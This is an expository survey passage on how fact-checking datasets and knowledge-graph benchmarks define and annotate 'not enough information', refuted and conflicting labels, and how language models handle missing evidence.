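Anyone can check an NEI label in InfoTabS by reading the infobox, which has nine rows on average. In FEVEROUS, an NEI label implies that none of Wikipedia's 95.6 million sentences and 11.8 million tables, alone or in combination, settles the claim, and no annotator can confirm that. Annotators spent an average of 165 seconds on a claim and had to submit it as NEI if they reached ten minutes. The label can therefore mean that Wikipedia lacks the information, that the annotator missed it or that time ran out.

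Thorne and colleagues measured how much evidence FEVER's annotators missed. Experts searched Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, for every sentence that bore on a sample of claims, and the regular annotators had found 72 per cent of that evidence. One good sentence is often enough to label a claim, so this doesn't mean that 28 per cent of the labels were wrong. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, the expert added 34 sentences, most of them from lists of his films. But a claim that only one obscure page can settle is easily mislabelled as NEI.

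*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) deals with this problem when combining the answers of three annotators. It ignores NEI votes if any annotator chose supported or refuted, because those judgements come with evidence. This makes sense when annotators have found different evidence, since one who finds the decisive page knows more than two who don't. It makes less sense when all three have read the same table, because an NEI vote is then a judgement about what the cells imply, and one annotator who reads hastily can overrule two who read carefully.

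An NEI label also depends on when the evidence was collected. FEVEROUS uses Wikipedia as it stood in December 2020, and later edits could have added the evidence missing for some of its NEI claims. *ClaimDB* (2026), a benchmark in which a model checks claims by querying databases with millions of records, likewise defines all three labels relative to a fixed snapshot. As in InfoTabS, the model is given all the evidence, but there is far too much to read, so it has to work out which queries would verify or refute the claim.

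The three datasets therefore use NEI to test different abilities. In InfoTabS and SEM-TAB-FACTS, a model has to identify claims that the given table neither supports nor refutes. In FEVEROUS, it also has to judge whether it has searched Wikipedia thoroughly enough to label a claim NEI. This is harder because a failed search and a real gap in Wikipedia leave the model with the same irrelevant evidence.

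### A neutral claim about dressage

People can disagree about whether even one short table has enough information to judge a claim. The dressage infobox lists "Team members" as "Individual and team at international levels". Gupta and colleagues give "A dressage athlete can participate in both individual and team events" as an example of a neutral claim.

A reader could reasonably call the claim supported, because the box shows that the sport has individual and team events, and "can" requires only that an athlete is able to enter both. But the row doesn't specify who may enter them, so a rule that made each rider choose one would be compatible with the box. Although Olympic riders do compete in both, that fact can't decide the label because it isn't in the box.

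How well the row supports the claim depends on how the reader understands "both". If it means that some athletes ride alone and others in teams, or that one athlete may do each at different times, the claim nearly follows from the row. If it means that one athlete may enter both events at the same championship, the claim needs a rule that the box doesn't give.

The box's supported claims also require some inference. "Mixed gender: Yes" supports the claim that both men and women compete in dressage, though a strict reader could object that the row might refer only to mixed teams. It is hard to state a rule that makes this claim supported and the claim about individual and team events neutral.

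The task's wording adds to the difficulty. Claim writers had to write a sentence that might or might not be true. Workers who later checked the claims had to say whether the table entailed the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. The claim about dressage athletes is clearly related to the table, so a checker who took "unrelated" literally would have had to choose between entailed and contradicted, and entailed is the closer of the two.

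Whether a claim is refuted or neutral also depends on how complete the infobox is. Gupta and colleagues assumed, when analysing the kinds of reasoning that claims require, that the infobox is correct and that each row lists everything relevant to it. Their example is the infobox for the band Jefferson Starship, which lists its record labels as RCA, Grunt and Epic. Under their assumption, this row refutes any claim that the band recorded for Motown. The claim that the band won many awards is neutral because there is no row for awards. The infobox is therefore closed for the values in a row and open for missing rows, much as TabFact's tables are closed for rows and open for columns. Gupta and colleagues admit that the assumption of completeness "need not be generally true", and they present it as part of their analysis, not as an instruction to the workers.

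### How background knowledge moves the line

A table could refute few claims if readers couldn't also use background knowledge. But the more of that knowledge a dataset allows, the fewer claims remain "not enough information" (NEI).

Gupta and colleagues give the example of the claim that someone "was born in summer", where the infobox says the person was born in New York in May. A reader who is allowed to use only the infobox has to answer "not enough information", because the infobox doesn't mention seasons. A reader who can also use common knowledge can call the claim refuted, since New York is in the northern hemisphere, where May is normally considered spring. Gupta and colleagues don't give a label for the claim.

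In the other example about seasons, which is even more sensitive, the claim is that Steven Spielberg was born in the winter of 1946. The infobox gives his birth date as 18 December 1946 and his birthplace as Ohio.

| What the reader may use | Label |
|---|---|
| only the infobox | NEI |
| Ohio is in the northern hemisphere, where December is a winter month | supported |
| winter in the northern hemisphere begins at the solstice, around 21 December | refuted |

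Gupta and colleagues intend December to count as a winter month. Someone who knows the astronomical definition of winter could get the opposite answer, and a more cautious reader could choose NEI.

Three graduate students examined 160 claims from the development set and judged that 78 of them (48.75 per cent) required knowledge or common sense from outside the table. The figure for MultiNLI, a dataset that uses ordinary text as its evidence, is 25.72 per cent. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because an infobox rarely states what kind of thing it describes, so readers have to infer it. Most of this knowledge is probably uncontroversial, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the labels are open to dispute. But a model can't label such claims correctly if it treats everything outside the infobox as unknown.

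There is no sharp boundary between knowledge that a reader may use and knowledge that goes too far. In another of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a table gives a man's height. The claim that he is tall may be a matter of opinion, and so neutral, if he is 6 feet tall, but common sense supports it if he is 8 feet tall. They don't say at what height the label changes. The Kamloops claim is a similar case. A reader familiar with Canadian government knows that a member of parliament has no special right to a vacant mayor's office, and might call the claim refuted.

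Aly and colleagues let FEVEROUS annotators use common sense but tell them to avoid relying on their own knowledge of the world. If a verdict depends on a further fact, such as that "the 60s" means 1960 to 1969, annotators should look for it on Wikipedia and highlight it as evidence. They may use very general knowledge without a source only if they can't find it there. In their guidelines, Aly and colleagues also warn against hasty inferences. For example, a goalkeeper who captains a team is usually its starting goalkeeper, but evidence that he is captain doesn't support the claim that he starts.

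The rule also stops annotators from using specialist knowledge. In an invented example, the claim is that Shakira was diagnosed with type II diabetes, and the evidence is that she was diagnosed with diabetes at the age of ten. Aly and colleagues write that a specialist would see that the claim is false, but that annotators should choose NEI because that knowledge goes beyond "common perception". But type II diabetes does occur in children, so NEI is the better answer even for a specialist.

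### "Shakira is Canadian"

Given a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer, the claim that she is Canadian is NEI in FEVER and refuted in FEVEROUS. It is NEI in FEVER because properties such as citizenship can have more than one value. FEVER's annotators added similar rules as they worked. An article that describes someone as an actor can't refute the claim that the person was also a lawyer. The claim that someone appeared in a film can be refuted only if the person was born after the film's release or first appeared on screen at least a few years after it. These rules make it fairly clear when to refute a claim, but many claims that most readers would reject are labelled NEI.

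Aly and colleagues call NEI a "forced and unnatural" verdict on the Shakira claim, because nothing in the article suggests that she could be Canadian. They therefore told annotators to ask themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" The claim is refuted if the annotator answers yes, and NEI if the annotator answers no or is in doubt.

This rule allows an annotator to treat the absence of a fact as evidence against it, and a little probability theory shows when that is justified. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true before one looks at the article, and $q$ the probability that the article would mention the fact if it were true. If the article doesn't mention it, the probability that the claim is true becomes

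$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10 per cent. If the article would almost certainly mention the fact, with $q$ at 90 per cent, its absence lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. If $q$ is only 10 per cent, the probability falls only to about 9 per cent. An article on a famous singer would very likely mention a second citizenship, so a reader has good reason to reject the claim about Shakira. A table of bridges with no column for designers wouldn't mention that a woman designed Harbour, so that claim should stay NEI. The rule therefore rejects only the claim about Shakira, while the closed-world reading would refute both claims and the open-world reading would refute neither.

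The weakness is that each annotator has to estimate $q$. Aly and colleagues concede that their approach "leaves potentially more room for ambiguity", because the verdict depends partly on what an annotator expects to find on a Wikipedia page. They also tell annotators to ignore how the dataset was made. An annotator who knew that many claims were altered versions of true sentences could guess that "Shakira is Canadian" began as "Shakira is Colombian", and so lower $p$ for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

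The verdict also depends on how much people expect a writer to reveal. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers normally give as much information as the listener needs, a principle known as the maxim of quantity. The FEVEROUS guidelines apply it to the claim that Lamb owned five sheep, where the evidence is that she owned many barnyard animals, "including two hens and four sheep". A writer who knew of five sheep would have written five, so annotators should refute the claim, even though someone with five sheep also has four. FEVER's annotators took numbers more literally. They agreed that if someone won five Academy Awards, the claim that the person won three is supported. A FEVEROUS annotator might find that claim misleading and refute it.

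*LLMpedia* (2026) returns to a strict rule. It turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia and has another model check the articles against evidence. The checking prompt allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement logically incompatible with the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". Without this rule, according to the paper, the checker would count missing information as factual error and exaggerate how often the encyclopedia is wrong. That is a good reason to be strict when counting errors, but the FEVEROUS answer is more useful to someone who just wants to know whether to believe that Shakira is Canadian.

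### How far annotators agree

Gupta and colleagues had five workers label each claim in the InfoTabS development and test sets. The table shows the results for the development set and three test sets. α1 resembles the training data, α2 has a few words changed by experts to reverse supported and refuted labels, and α3 covers new topics.

| Set | Human accuracy (%) | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Claims with no majority |
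|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 79.8 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 116 |
| α1 | 84.0 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 45 |
| α2 | 83.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 58 |
| α3 | 79.3 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 79 |

Gupta and colleagues emphasise the Cohen's kappas of 0.74 to 0.80, which compare the majority label with the label the writer intended. Fleiss' kappa, which measures how well the five workers agreed with one another, is much lower.

The Cohen figures also leave out claims on which there was no majority. In the development set, 1,791 claims had a full set of labels, and the workers reached a majority on 1,675 of them. The majority label matched the writer's in 1,429 cases, or 85.3 per cent. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is a third, which gives

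$$\kappa = \frac{0.853 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} = 0.78$$

This is the published value. If claims without a majority count as failures, agreement falls to 79.8 per cent, which is the published human accuracy, and the same formula gives 0.70. When five people choose among three labels, the only split without a majority is 2–2–1, so the workers used all three labels (supported, refuted and neutral) on each of those 116 claims.

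The gold label therefore differs from the label most readers chose in about a fifth of the development set. When a model's label differs from the gold label on one of these claims, the model may have made an error, or its label may match the one most readers chose. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many of the disagreements involved the neutral label.

For SEM-TAB-FACTS, Wang and colleagues had three of the paper's authors label the same 102 statements, and they agreed unanimously on all but five, or 95 per cent. That is very good agreement, but the three had designed the task and could be expected to share an understanding of it. One person then labelled the rest of the development set. For the test set, one author labelled the statements and the other two checked the labels.

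FEVEROUS has a kappa of 0.65, both for pairs of annotators and for groups of three. Kappa was 0.92 when two annotators highlighted identical evidence, which happened for 42 per cent of claims, and 0.11 when their evidence did not overlap. Aly and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from searching for evidence rather than choosing a verdict, and they cite the 0.92 to defend the question about being misled.

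The figure is weaker support than it looks, because the evidence that annotators highlight depends on their verdict. They must highlight evidence for every part of a supported claim, but only the contradicting evidence for a refuted one. Annotators who disagree about a long claim will therefore seldom highlight the same cells, even if they have read the same page. Comparing only annotations with identical evidence thus removes many disagreements about interpretation, along with those caused by finding different evidence.

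In a third of the disagreements between pairs of annotators, one had chosen NEI, although only 5 per cent of claims have that label. This figure can be used to estimate how often two annotators agree on NEI. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, a kappa of 0.65 means that pairs disagreed on about 18.5 per cent of claims. A third of those disagreements involved NEI, so about 6.2 of every 100 pairs contained exactly one vote for it. At NEI's overall frequency, 100 pairs should contain about 9.7 votes for it. The remaining 3.5 votes must come from pairs in which both annotators chose NEI. When one annotator chose NEI, the other therefore agreed only about 36 per cent of the time. For supported, the same method gives between 84 and 89 per cent.

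Aly and colleagues attribute the problem to searching, because one annotator may find the evidence when the other doesn't. That is plausible, but annotators also use the judgement about being misled to separate refuted from NEI, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. Either way, an individual NEI label in FEVEROUS is much less certain than the overall kappa suggests.

Another response is to set aside claims whose labels careful readers disagree on. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) looks for ambiguous and mislabelled examples in existing fact-checking benchmarks, using language models to flag suspicious cases and then reviewing them by hand. Even after filtering out unverifiable statements, it finds examples with debatable labels, and it puts the ambiguous ones in a separate set called GrayFacts. This avoids penalising a model for a defensible answer, but it also removes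 the borderline cases that the definition of NEI is supposed to settle.

### Merging refuted and NEI

If annotators can't reliably separate refuted claims from those with not enough information (NEI), a dataset can combine the two labels. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of 22,245 conversational replies to be checked against Wikipedia. Annotators gave each reply one of three labels. NEI covered both factual statements that the evidence couldn't settle and replies that contained only opinions or personal information, such as "I haven't been but want to!"

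Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance much as kappa does) of 0.68 for replies written by people and 0.58 for computer-generated ones. Workers confused refuted with NEI, and sometimes labelled a claim NEI because they had missed evidence on Wikipedia that refuted it. Gupta, Wu and colleagues kept the three labels in the dataset but ran an additional test that merged refuted and NEI into a single label, "not supported". Given the correct evidence, their best system was 80.6 per cent accurate on that test, up from 69.2 with three labels. Part of the rise comes automatically from merging two labels.

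One example from Gupta, Wu and colleagues shows how easily "refuted" and "not enough information" (NEI) can be confused. A reply states that Japanese originated in prehistoric times, when many cultures spoke to one another. The evidence is that little is known of the language's prehistory. The gold label is "refuted", and they remark that humans can work this out while all the models they tested fail. Four of the six models answered NEI, which seems the better answer, because evidence that little is known about something doesn't show that a particular statement about it is false.

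*VeriTrail* (2025), a method for detecting statements that a language model's source documents don't support, also merges the labels, but only after annotators have applied them separately. They could choose "at least one part is refuted", for which they had to supply the refuting evidence, or "insufficient evidence". Both then count as "not fully supported". Requiring evidence is a useful check on the annotators, and anyone who needs the distinction can recover it.

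Merging the two labels may not matter to someone deciding whether to publish a sentence, who may need to know only that it lacks support. But an editor choosing between correcting the sentence and looking for a better source needs to know which label applies.

### Insufficient and conflicting evidence

So far, NEI has meant that there is too little evidence. A claim can also be hard to settle because the evidence conflicts. Suppose the bridge table gives 1958 as the year Mill opened, while a sentence on the same page gives 1961. The claim that Mill opened in 1958 does not lack evidence, but a reader has to decide which source to trust.

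| | No evidence against the claim | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence for the claim** | supported | conflicting |
| **No evidence for the claim** | insufficient | refuted |

InfoTabS, SEM-TAB-FACTS and FEVEROUS have no label for conflicting evidence. Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem in InfoTabS by assuming that the infobox is correct. The tool that Wang and colleagues used for SEM-TAB-FACTS had a checkbox for tables with conflicting sets of cells related to a statement, but they didn't make this a label. In FEVEROUS, an annotator may give up to three sets of evidence for a claim, but all must lead to the same verdict. Wikipedia does contain conflicts, though Thorne and colleagues found only five cases of contradictory evidence among 961 errors their system made on FEVER. In one of them, a page ranked Pakistan's economy as the 41st largest in the world and another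 ranked it 42nd.

Fact-checkers encounter conflicting evidence more often when they check public claims. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives claims that journalists have checked one of four labels: supported, refuted, "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers contradictory evidence and claims that are true but misleading, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only stood unopposed. Annotators must choose "not enough evidence" if a claim merely lacks support, even though many fact-checking organisations would call it false.

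The claim about Alice would be hard to label in FEVEROUS. It is literally true, so the evidence supports it, but a reader who learned that she had never had an opponent would probably feel misled, which would make the claim refuted under the guideline question. Aly and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset does not account for cherry-picking.

Some datasets put mixed verdicts under NEI instead. *CHEF* (2022), a Chinese fact-checking dataset, also uses claims from fact-checking articles but has only three labels. Annotators label a claim "not enough information" if the article concludes that it is mostly true, partially true, mostly false or a mixture, even though the evidence may be ample and clear. In FEVEROUS, a claim with one false part is refuted even if the rest is true, so a "mostly true" claim could be NEI in CHEF and refuted in FEVEROUS. A model trained on one of these datasets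 would learn the wrong rule for the other.

A separate label for conflict can be rare and is hard to validate. In VeriTrail, "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution" made up only 1.6 per cent of the annotators' labels. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) uses AVeriTeC's conflicting label to test whether language models acting as judges pick a side when they should report a conflict, and finds that they use the verdicts for conflicting and insufficient evidence too seldom. An independent check of the conflicting labels was started but not finished, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements with the dataset.

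## What a missing triple means in a knowledge graph

If a knowledge graph has no triple for a claim, the claim may be false, or it may be true but unrecorded. A benchmark that checks claims against a graph therefore needs a rule for missing triples, and that rule determines many of its labels.

### Three rules

Write a claim as a triple $(s, r, o)$, for instance (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Paris), and suppose that the graph doesn't contain it.

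- Under the closed-world rule, the claim is refuted.
- Under the open-world rule, it is NEI, unless the graph entails that the claim is false.
- Under a local rule, it is refuted if the graph has another object for the same $s$ and $r$ and one takes $r$ to be complete. Otherwise it is NEI.

*A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) states the open-world rule. Given a consistent graph and its logical constraints, a claim is entailed if it holds in every possible world that fits them, contradictory if it holds in none, and undetermined if it holds in some but not others. Triples alone can't contradict a claim, so a contradiction also requires a constraint, such as "a person has only one birthplace". With this constraint, the triple (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw) rules out Paris as her birthplace but not Poland, because Warsaw is in Poland.

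The best-known local rule is the partial completeness assumption, which is that if the graph has at least one object for a given subject and relation, it has all of them. Razniewski and colleagues describe it in their survey. Another survey, *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), reports that researchers commonly use this assumption to decide which missing triples can serve as false examples in training.

The table applies the three rules to six missing triples. Razniewski and colleagues' sample graph gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and lists two awards, the Nobel Prize in Physics and the Franklin Medal, but no spouse. The examples assume that the graph also has nothing on Pierre Curie and lists Richard Burton as Elizabeth Taylor's only husband. The open-world column assumes the constraint on birthplaces.

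| Missing claim | In reality | Closed-world | Open-world | Local, with $r$ taken as complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Paris | false | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| Pierre Curie was born in Paris | true | refuted | NEI | NEI |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry | true | refuted | NEI | refuted |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Peace Prize | false | refuted | NEI | refuted |
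| Marie Curie was married to Pierre Curie | true | refuted | NEI | NEI |
| Elizabeth Taylor was married to Eddie Fisher | true | refuted | NEI | refuted |

The rules disagree about birthplaces only when the graph lists no birthplace, but they disagree about awards and spouses even when it lists an award or spouse. Each rule gives the two Nobel claims the same label, although one is true and the other false, because the graph contains the same evidence about both.

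If we assume that only single-valued relations are complete, the local rule gives the same labels as the open-world rule with its constraint. The two rules differ only for relations with several values, where applying the local rule means assuming that the graph's lists are complete. Razniewski and colleagues review experiments that tried to predict whether such lists were complete, using clues such as the subject's popularity and whether the list had stopped growing. On two large graphs, YAGO and Wikidata, the predictions reached F1 scores of 90 to 100 per cent for every relation tested except spouses, or nine of ten.

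A model can follow these rules only if it knows which one applies. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) tested this by keeping the facts fixed and changing the stated rule. In one scenario, a piece of software may go live if it has passed its tests and been approved, but the facts include only the passed tests. The claim that it may go live is unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world rule. Their local rule depends on which relations the prompt lists as complete, not on whether the graph has another object for the same subject and relation.

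The benchmark presents each of its 320 scenarios under all three rules, and the right answer changes with the rule in 192 of them. A system that always applies the same rule gets 70 per cent of the answers right but gets all three right in none of those 192 scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly but got all three answers right in only 77 per cent of the 192. The local rule was the hardest. When the prompt declared a relation complete, Mistral Medium 3.5 correctly answered "false" only 57 per cent of the time and often answered "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, scored 99 per cent on the 192 scenarios, so the instructions are clear enough to follow.

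### How FactKG makes refuted claims

FactKG has no label for "not enough information", so every claim that the graph doesn't support has to count as refuted. Kim and colleagues built the claims, which fall into five reasoning types, from WebNLG, a collection of sentences paired with the DBpedia triples they express. Each original sentence is therefore a supported claim with known evidence.

| Type | Share of claims | Example of a supported claim | Evidence needed |
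|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 18% | Meyer Werft built AIDAstella | one triple |
| Conjunction | 34% | AIDA Cruises operated AIDAstella, which Meyer Werft built | several triples |
| Multi-hop | 25% | A company in Papenburg built AIDAstella | a path through an unnamed company |
| Existence | 8% | Meyer Werft had a parent company | any triple with this subject and relation |
| Negation | 14% | Meyer Werft, not in New York, built AIDAstella | depends on the claim being negated |

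To make most refuted claims, Kim and colleagues replaced an entity in a supported claim with another of the same type, as in "AIDAstella was built by Samsung". A random replacement can leave the claim true, for example when "America" replaces "Washington, D.C." in a sentence about where the White House is. They therefore required the new entity to be more than four steps away in DBpedia from every entity in the original claim. A language-inference model also had to classify the old and new sentences as contradictory in both orders. Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 claims made by substitution, and both judged 99.4 per cent of them to be refuted.

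When the new entity replaces the object, the result fits the local rule. For example, DBpedia lists a builder other than Samsung for AIDAstella. The distance requirement also helps with relations that have several values, because someone's unrecorded second husband is probably linked to them in another way, perhaps through a film they both appeared in. When the new entity replaces the subject, the graph may not have a competing object for the new subject.

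Kim and colleagues also made refuted claims by replacing the relation, for example by turning a current team into a former one. Director, producer and writer are in the same group of interchangeable relations, so a claim that someone directed a film can become a claim that they wrote it. But many directors write their own films, so a triple naming a film's director is no evidence that the same person didn't write it. Neither the open-world rule nor a cautious local rule would refute the new claim.

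### Existence and negation claims

An existence claim asserts that a subject has some object for a relation, without naming it, as in "Obama had a spouse". It is supported if the graph has any triple with that subject and relation. To create refuted existence claims, Kim and colleagues paired an entity with a relation it lacks in the graph. Because the graph then has no object for that entity and relation, these claims would be NEI under the local rule and are refuted only under the closed-world rule.

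Kim and colleagues limited existence claims to 22 relations that produce realistic sentences, including parent company, spouse, child, religion, award and university. A missing parent company may well mean the firm is independent, but a missing spouse or religion often means nobody entered it. In Razniewski and colleagues' sample graph, "Marie Curie had a spouse" would be refuted.

A missing triple can support a negated claim. "Apple did not have a parent company", for example, can be supported only by the absence of a triple, so anyone who takes the open-world reading would have to label it NEI. Other negated claims can be checked against a triple that is present. A triple naming Meyer Werft as the builder refutes "AIDAstella was not built by Meyer Werft" under any of the three rules.

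For negated multi-hop claims, Kim and colleagues check for a suitable path, but they describe the check in two ways. In the main text, the claim that AIDAstella was built by a company "not in Papenburg" is supported if the builder has a location other than Papenburg, which resembles the local rule. In an appendix, for a similar claim about New York, they look for a builder with no link to New York, which resembles the closed-world rule. The two versions give different results if the builder has no recorded location, or if it has both the location named in the claim and another one. If DBpedia listed both Papenburg and Germany as Meyer Werft's location, the first version would support the claim that the builder is not in Papenburg.

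Some negated claims are also difficult because of their wording. FactKG labels "AIDAstella was not built by Samsung in Papenburg" refuted, although most readers would call it true. The label makes sense if the sentence is read as two claims, that Samsung didn't build the ship and that Samsung is in Papenburg, because the second is false. Kim and colleagues also rewrote many claims in a conversational style. Adding "I wish that" before a true claim changes its label to refuted, because people usually wish for things that haven't happened.

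### Two-label methods since FactKG

*Fact or Fiction?* (Opsahl, 2024) shows how much a model can learn from the triples around a missing one. Opsahl trained BERT on FactKG with different selections of triples. The model got 80.2 per cent of one-hop claims right when given only triples that linked two entities named in the claim, and 97.4 per cent when given every triple that touched a named entity. The larger selection includes competing objects, such as a ship's real builder when the claim names the wrong one, and also shows whether a relation is missing. Accuracy on existence claims rose from 59.1 to 97.3 per cent, as one would expect if the model had learned to treat a missing relation as grounds for "refuted".

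With the larger selection, BERT reached 93.5 per cent on the whole test set, compared with 69.0 from the claims alone. *DARE*, a 2026 method that isn't trained on FactKG, reaches 88.1 per cent with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Its claim to the best accuracy on the dataset is wrong, since Opsahl's result, which its comparison table omits, is higher. The two approaches aren't equivalent, though, because a model trained on nearly 90,000 FactKG examples can learn the dataset's conventions for missing triples, while a model without that training has to get them from its instructions.

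The method works in rounds:

1. It collects the triples around the entities in the claim and keeps the most relevant.
2. The model argues for the claim and against it, and gives each side a confidence score from 0 to 1.
3. If the best scores so far for the two sides differ by at least 0.5, the model gives a verdict. Otherwise the search moves on to the entities that it has just found.
4. After five rounds, the model must choose supported or refuted, even if the scores are still close.

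One example in *DARE* is the claim that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada, where French is one of the languages. In the first round, the system finds a birthplace in Canada but nothing about languages, and the scores are 0.55 for the claim and 0.45 against. NEI would be a reasonable label at that point. In the second round, the system finds the triple about French, and the scores change to 0.95 for and 0.10 against. The system could therefore use the gap between the scores to decide when to abstain, but it uses the gap only to decide whether to keep searching.

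The prompt includes a rule for missing triples. If the claim names one object and the evidence names another, confidence that the claim is false "should be very high". This works for birthplaces, because a person has only one, but it would also refute the claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry if the evidence listed only her prize in Physics. If the retrieved facts are irrelevant, the prompt tells the model to use its own knowledge. The answer then no longer depends on the graph, but a user who sees only "refuted" can't tell that.

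The final prompt in *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) contains a similar conflict. It includes a warning that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily make a triple wrong, but the only permitted answers are "Correct" and "Incorrect", and the model has to give the likelier one. Older methods that score a claim by the paths between its entities have the same problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a missing path is not evidence of falsity under the open-world assumption, but that people routinely interpret the scores as if it were.

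### Evaluations with a third answer

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, prompt language models to list all the facts they can about an entity as triples. A second model then compares each triple with passages from Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents, and labels it as entailed, contradicted, or "cannot be determined". It must also use the third label when the passages conflict, so that label covers both missing and conflicting evidence.

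The third answer also depends on how much evidence the judge receives. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 documents contain 55 per cent of the information in 50 documents and 41 per cent of that in 200. The judge receives only the ten most relevant short passages, so some triples will be undetermined only because the supporting page was not selected.

Precision, the main score, is the share of a model's triples that the passages entail, so a contradicted triple and an undetermined one lower it equally. GPT-5.4 has a precision of 84.4 per cent, but the other 15.6 per cent of its triples aren't necessarily false. To test the judge, Giordano and Razniewski gave it triples taken from Wikipedia, and it accepted 91.5 per cent of them. When they replaced each object with one from another entity's triple with the same relation, it accepted 2.2 per cent. The test shows that the judge rarely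 accepts a false triple, but not whether it can tell a contradicted triple from an undetermined one. The judge agreed with human labels on 80 per cent of a set of 200 triples.

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses different grades for a graph of 100 million triples extracted from GPT-4.1. An automatic check of 1,000 triples against web searches rated 75.5 per cent true, 5.0 per cent plausible and 19.5 per cent false. "Plausible" suggests that a triple is probably true, whereas NEI doesn't favour either side. Hu and colleagues also graded the subjects of the triples, using "unverifiable" rather than "false" as the lowest grade.

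A manual check of 100 triples found 75 per cent true and 14 per cent false. The automatic check may have counted some triples as false because it found no support for them, but with such a small manual sample, the difference between the two checks could also be due to chance. Hu and colleagues report that some triples remained undecidable in both checks, mostly because parts of them made no sense, and more evidence would not make such triples decidable.

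Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, leave the third category out of the score. Their system splits a medical answer into claims and looks for paths between the entities in a medical graph. If it can't match an entity to the graph, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and ignores it. This avoids penalising an answer for gaps in the graph's vocabulary, but an answer with nine unverifiable claims and one supported claim is scored only on the supported one. Even when the entities match, the fact connecting them may be missing from the graph, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps can make true claims look false.

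### Adding "unknown" to medical verification

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, measured what happens when a model is allowed to answer "unknown". They had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each of the 3,996 answer options separately for 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MedReason, a medical dataset. In one condition, the models used their own knowledge. In the other, they could use only the dataset's written chain of reasoning, which follows paths in a medical knowledge graph.

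| Evidence | Model | Accuracy, true or false only | Accuracy with "unknown" allowed | Options answered true or false | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | GPT-5.5 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 97.9 | 89.7 |
| Own knowledge | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 99.7 | 84.5 |
| Graph-based reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 95.6 | 92.9 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| Graph-based reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

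Every option is either right or wrong, so "unknown" always counts as an error. With the graph-based reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for 3.2 per cent of the options, and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than when it had to choose. If its other answers stayed the same, it had previously been right on roughly 84 per cent of those options. That is below its usual accuracy, so the model did answer "unknown" on harder cases, but these abstentions replaced far more right answers than wrong ones.

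Ranjan and colleagues conclude that graph-based evidence makes abstention more selective, but the same calculation gives the opposite result for GPT-5.5. When it used its own knowledge, it had been right about only half of the options that it later called unknown. A likely explanation is that the chain of reasoning leads to the correct answer and may not mention the other options. An unmentioned option is then usually wrong, so a model forced to choose will usually be right to call it false. The closed-world rule therefore works well on this test because of how multiple-choice questions are built.

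In a second experiment, the models wrote the chain of reasoning themselves. The prompt for judging each option defines "false" as "contradicted or not supported" and "unknown" as impossible to infer confidently. An option that the reasoning never mentions fits both definitions. Whenever a model answered "unknown", the system looked up the option in SNOMED CT, a standard medical terminology, and judged all the options for that question again. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 92.0 to 96.2 per cent, a gain of about 170 options. The model had first labelled only 64 of these "unknown". It had labelled the rest true or false, and their labels perhaps changed because the second prompt states that exactly one option is correct, so a new judgement on one option can change the judgements on the others.

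### What "refuted" can mean in an incomplete graph

A refuted label in a two-way dataset can mean that the triple is missing from the graph, that the graph contradicts the claim, or that the claim is false in reality. If the graph is complete and correct, these three always occur together. But DBpedia is incomplete, and FactKG uses its October 2015 version, so a marriage from 2020 is missing from the graph even if other sources document it well.

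As with the claim that Shakira is Canadian, a triple's absence is strong evidence against it only if the graph would probably have included it if it were true. That depends on the graph's recall for the relation, which is the share of the relation's true triples that the graph contains. Razniewski and colleagues suppose that Marie Curie won 37 awards and that their sample graph lists two of them, a recall of 5.4 per cent. With recall that low, the absence of another award is almost no evidence that she did not win it. Treating missing triples the same way for every relation does not account for differences in recall.

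There is still a good case for FactKG's two labels. Its claims begin as sentences with known triples, and most refuted claims come from controlled changes to these sentences, not from arbitrary claims missing from DBpedia. The graduate students found few mistakes among the changed claims. Opsahl notes that FactKG also comes with a smaller version of DBpedia containing only the relevant entries. Within this curated part of the graph, a "refuted" claim is usually false, even though a missing triple in DBpedia as a whole often doesn't mean that a claim is false.

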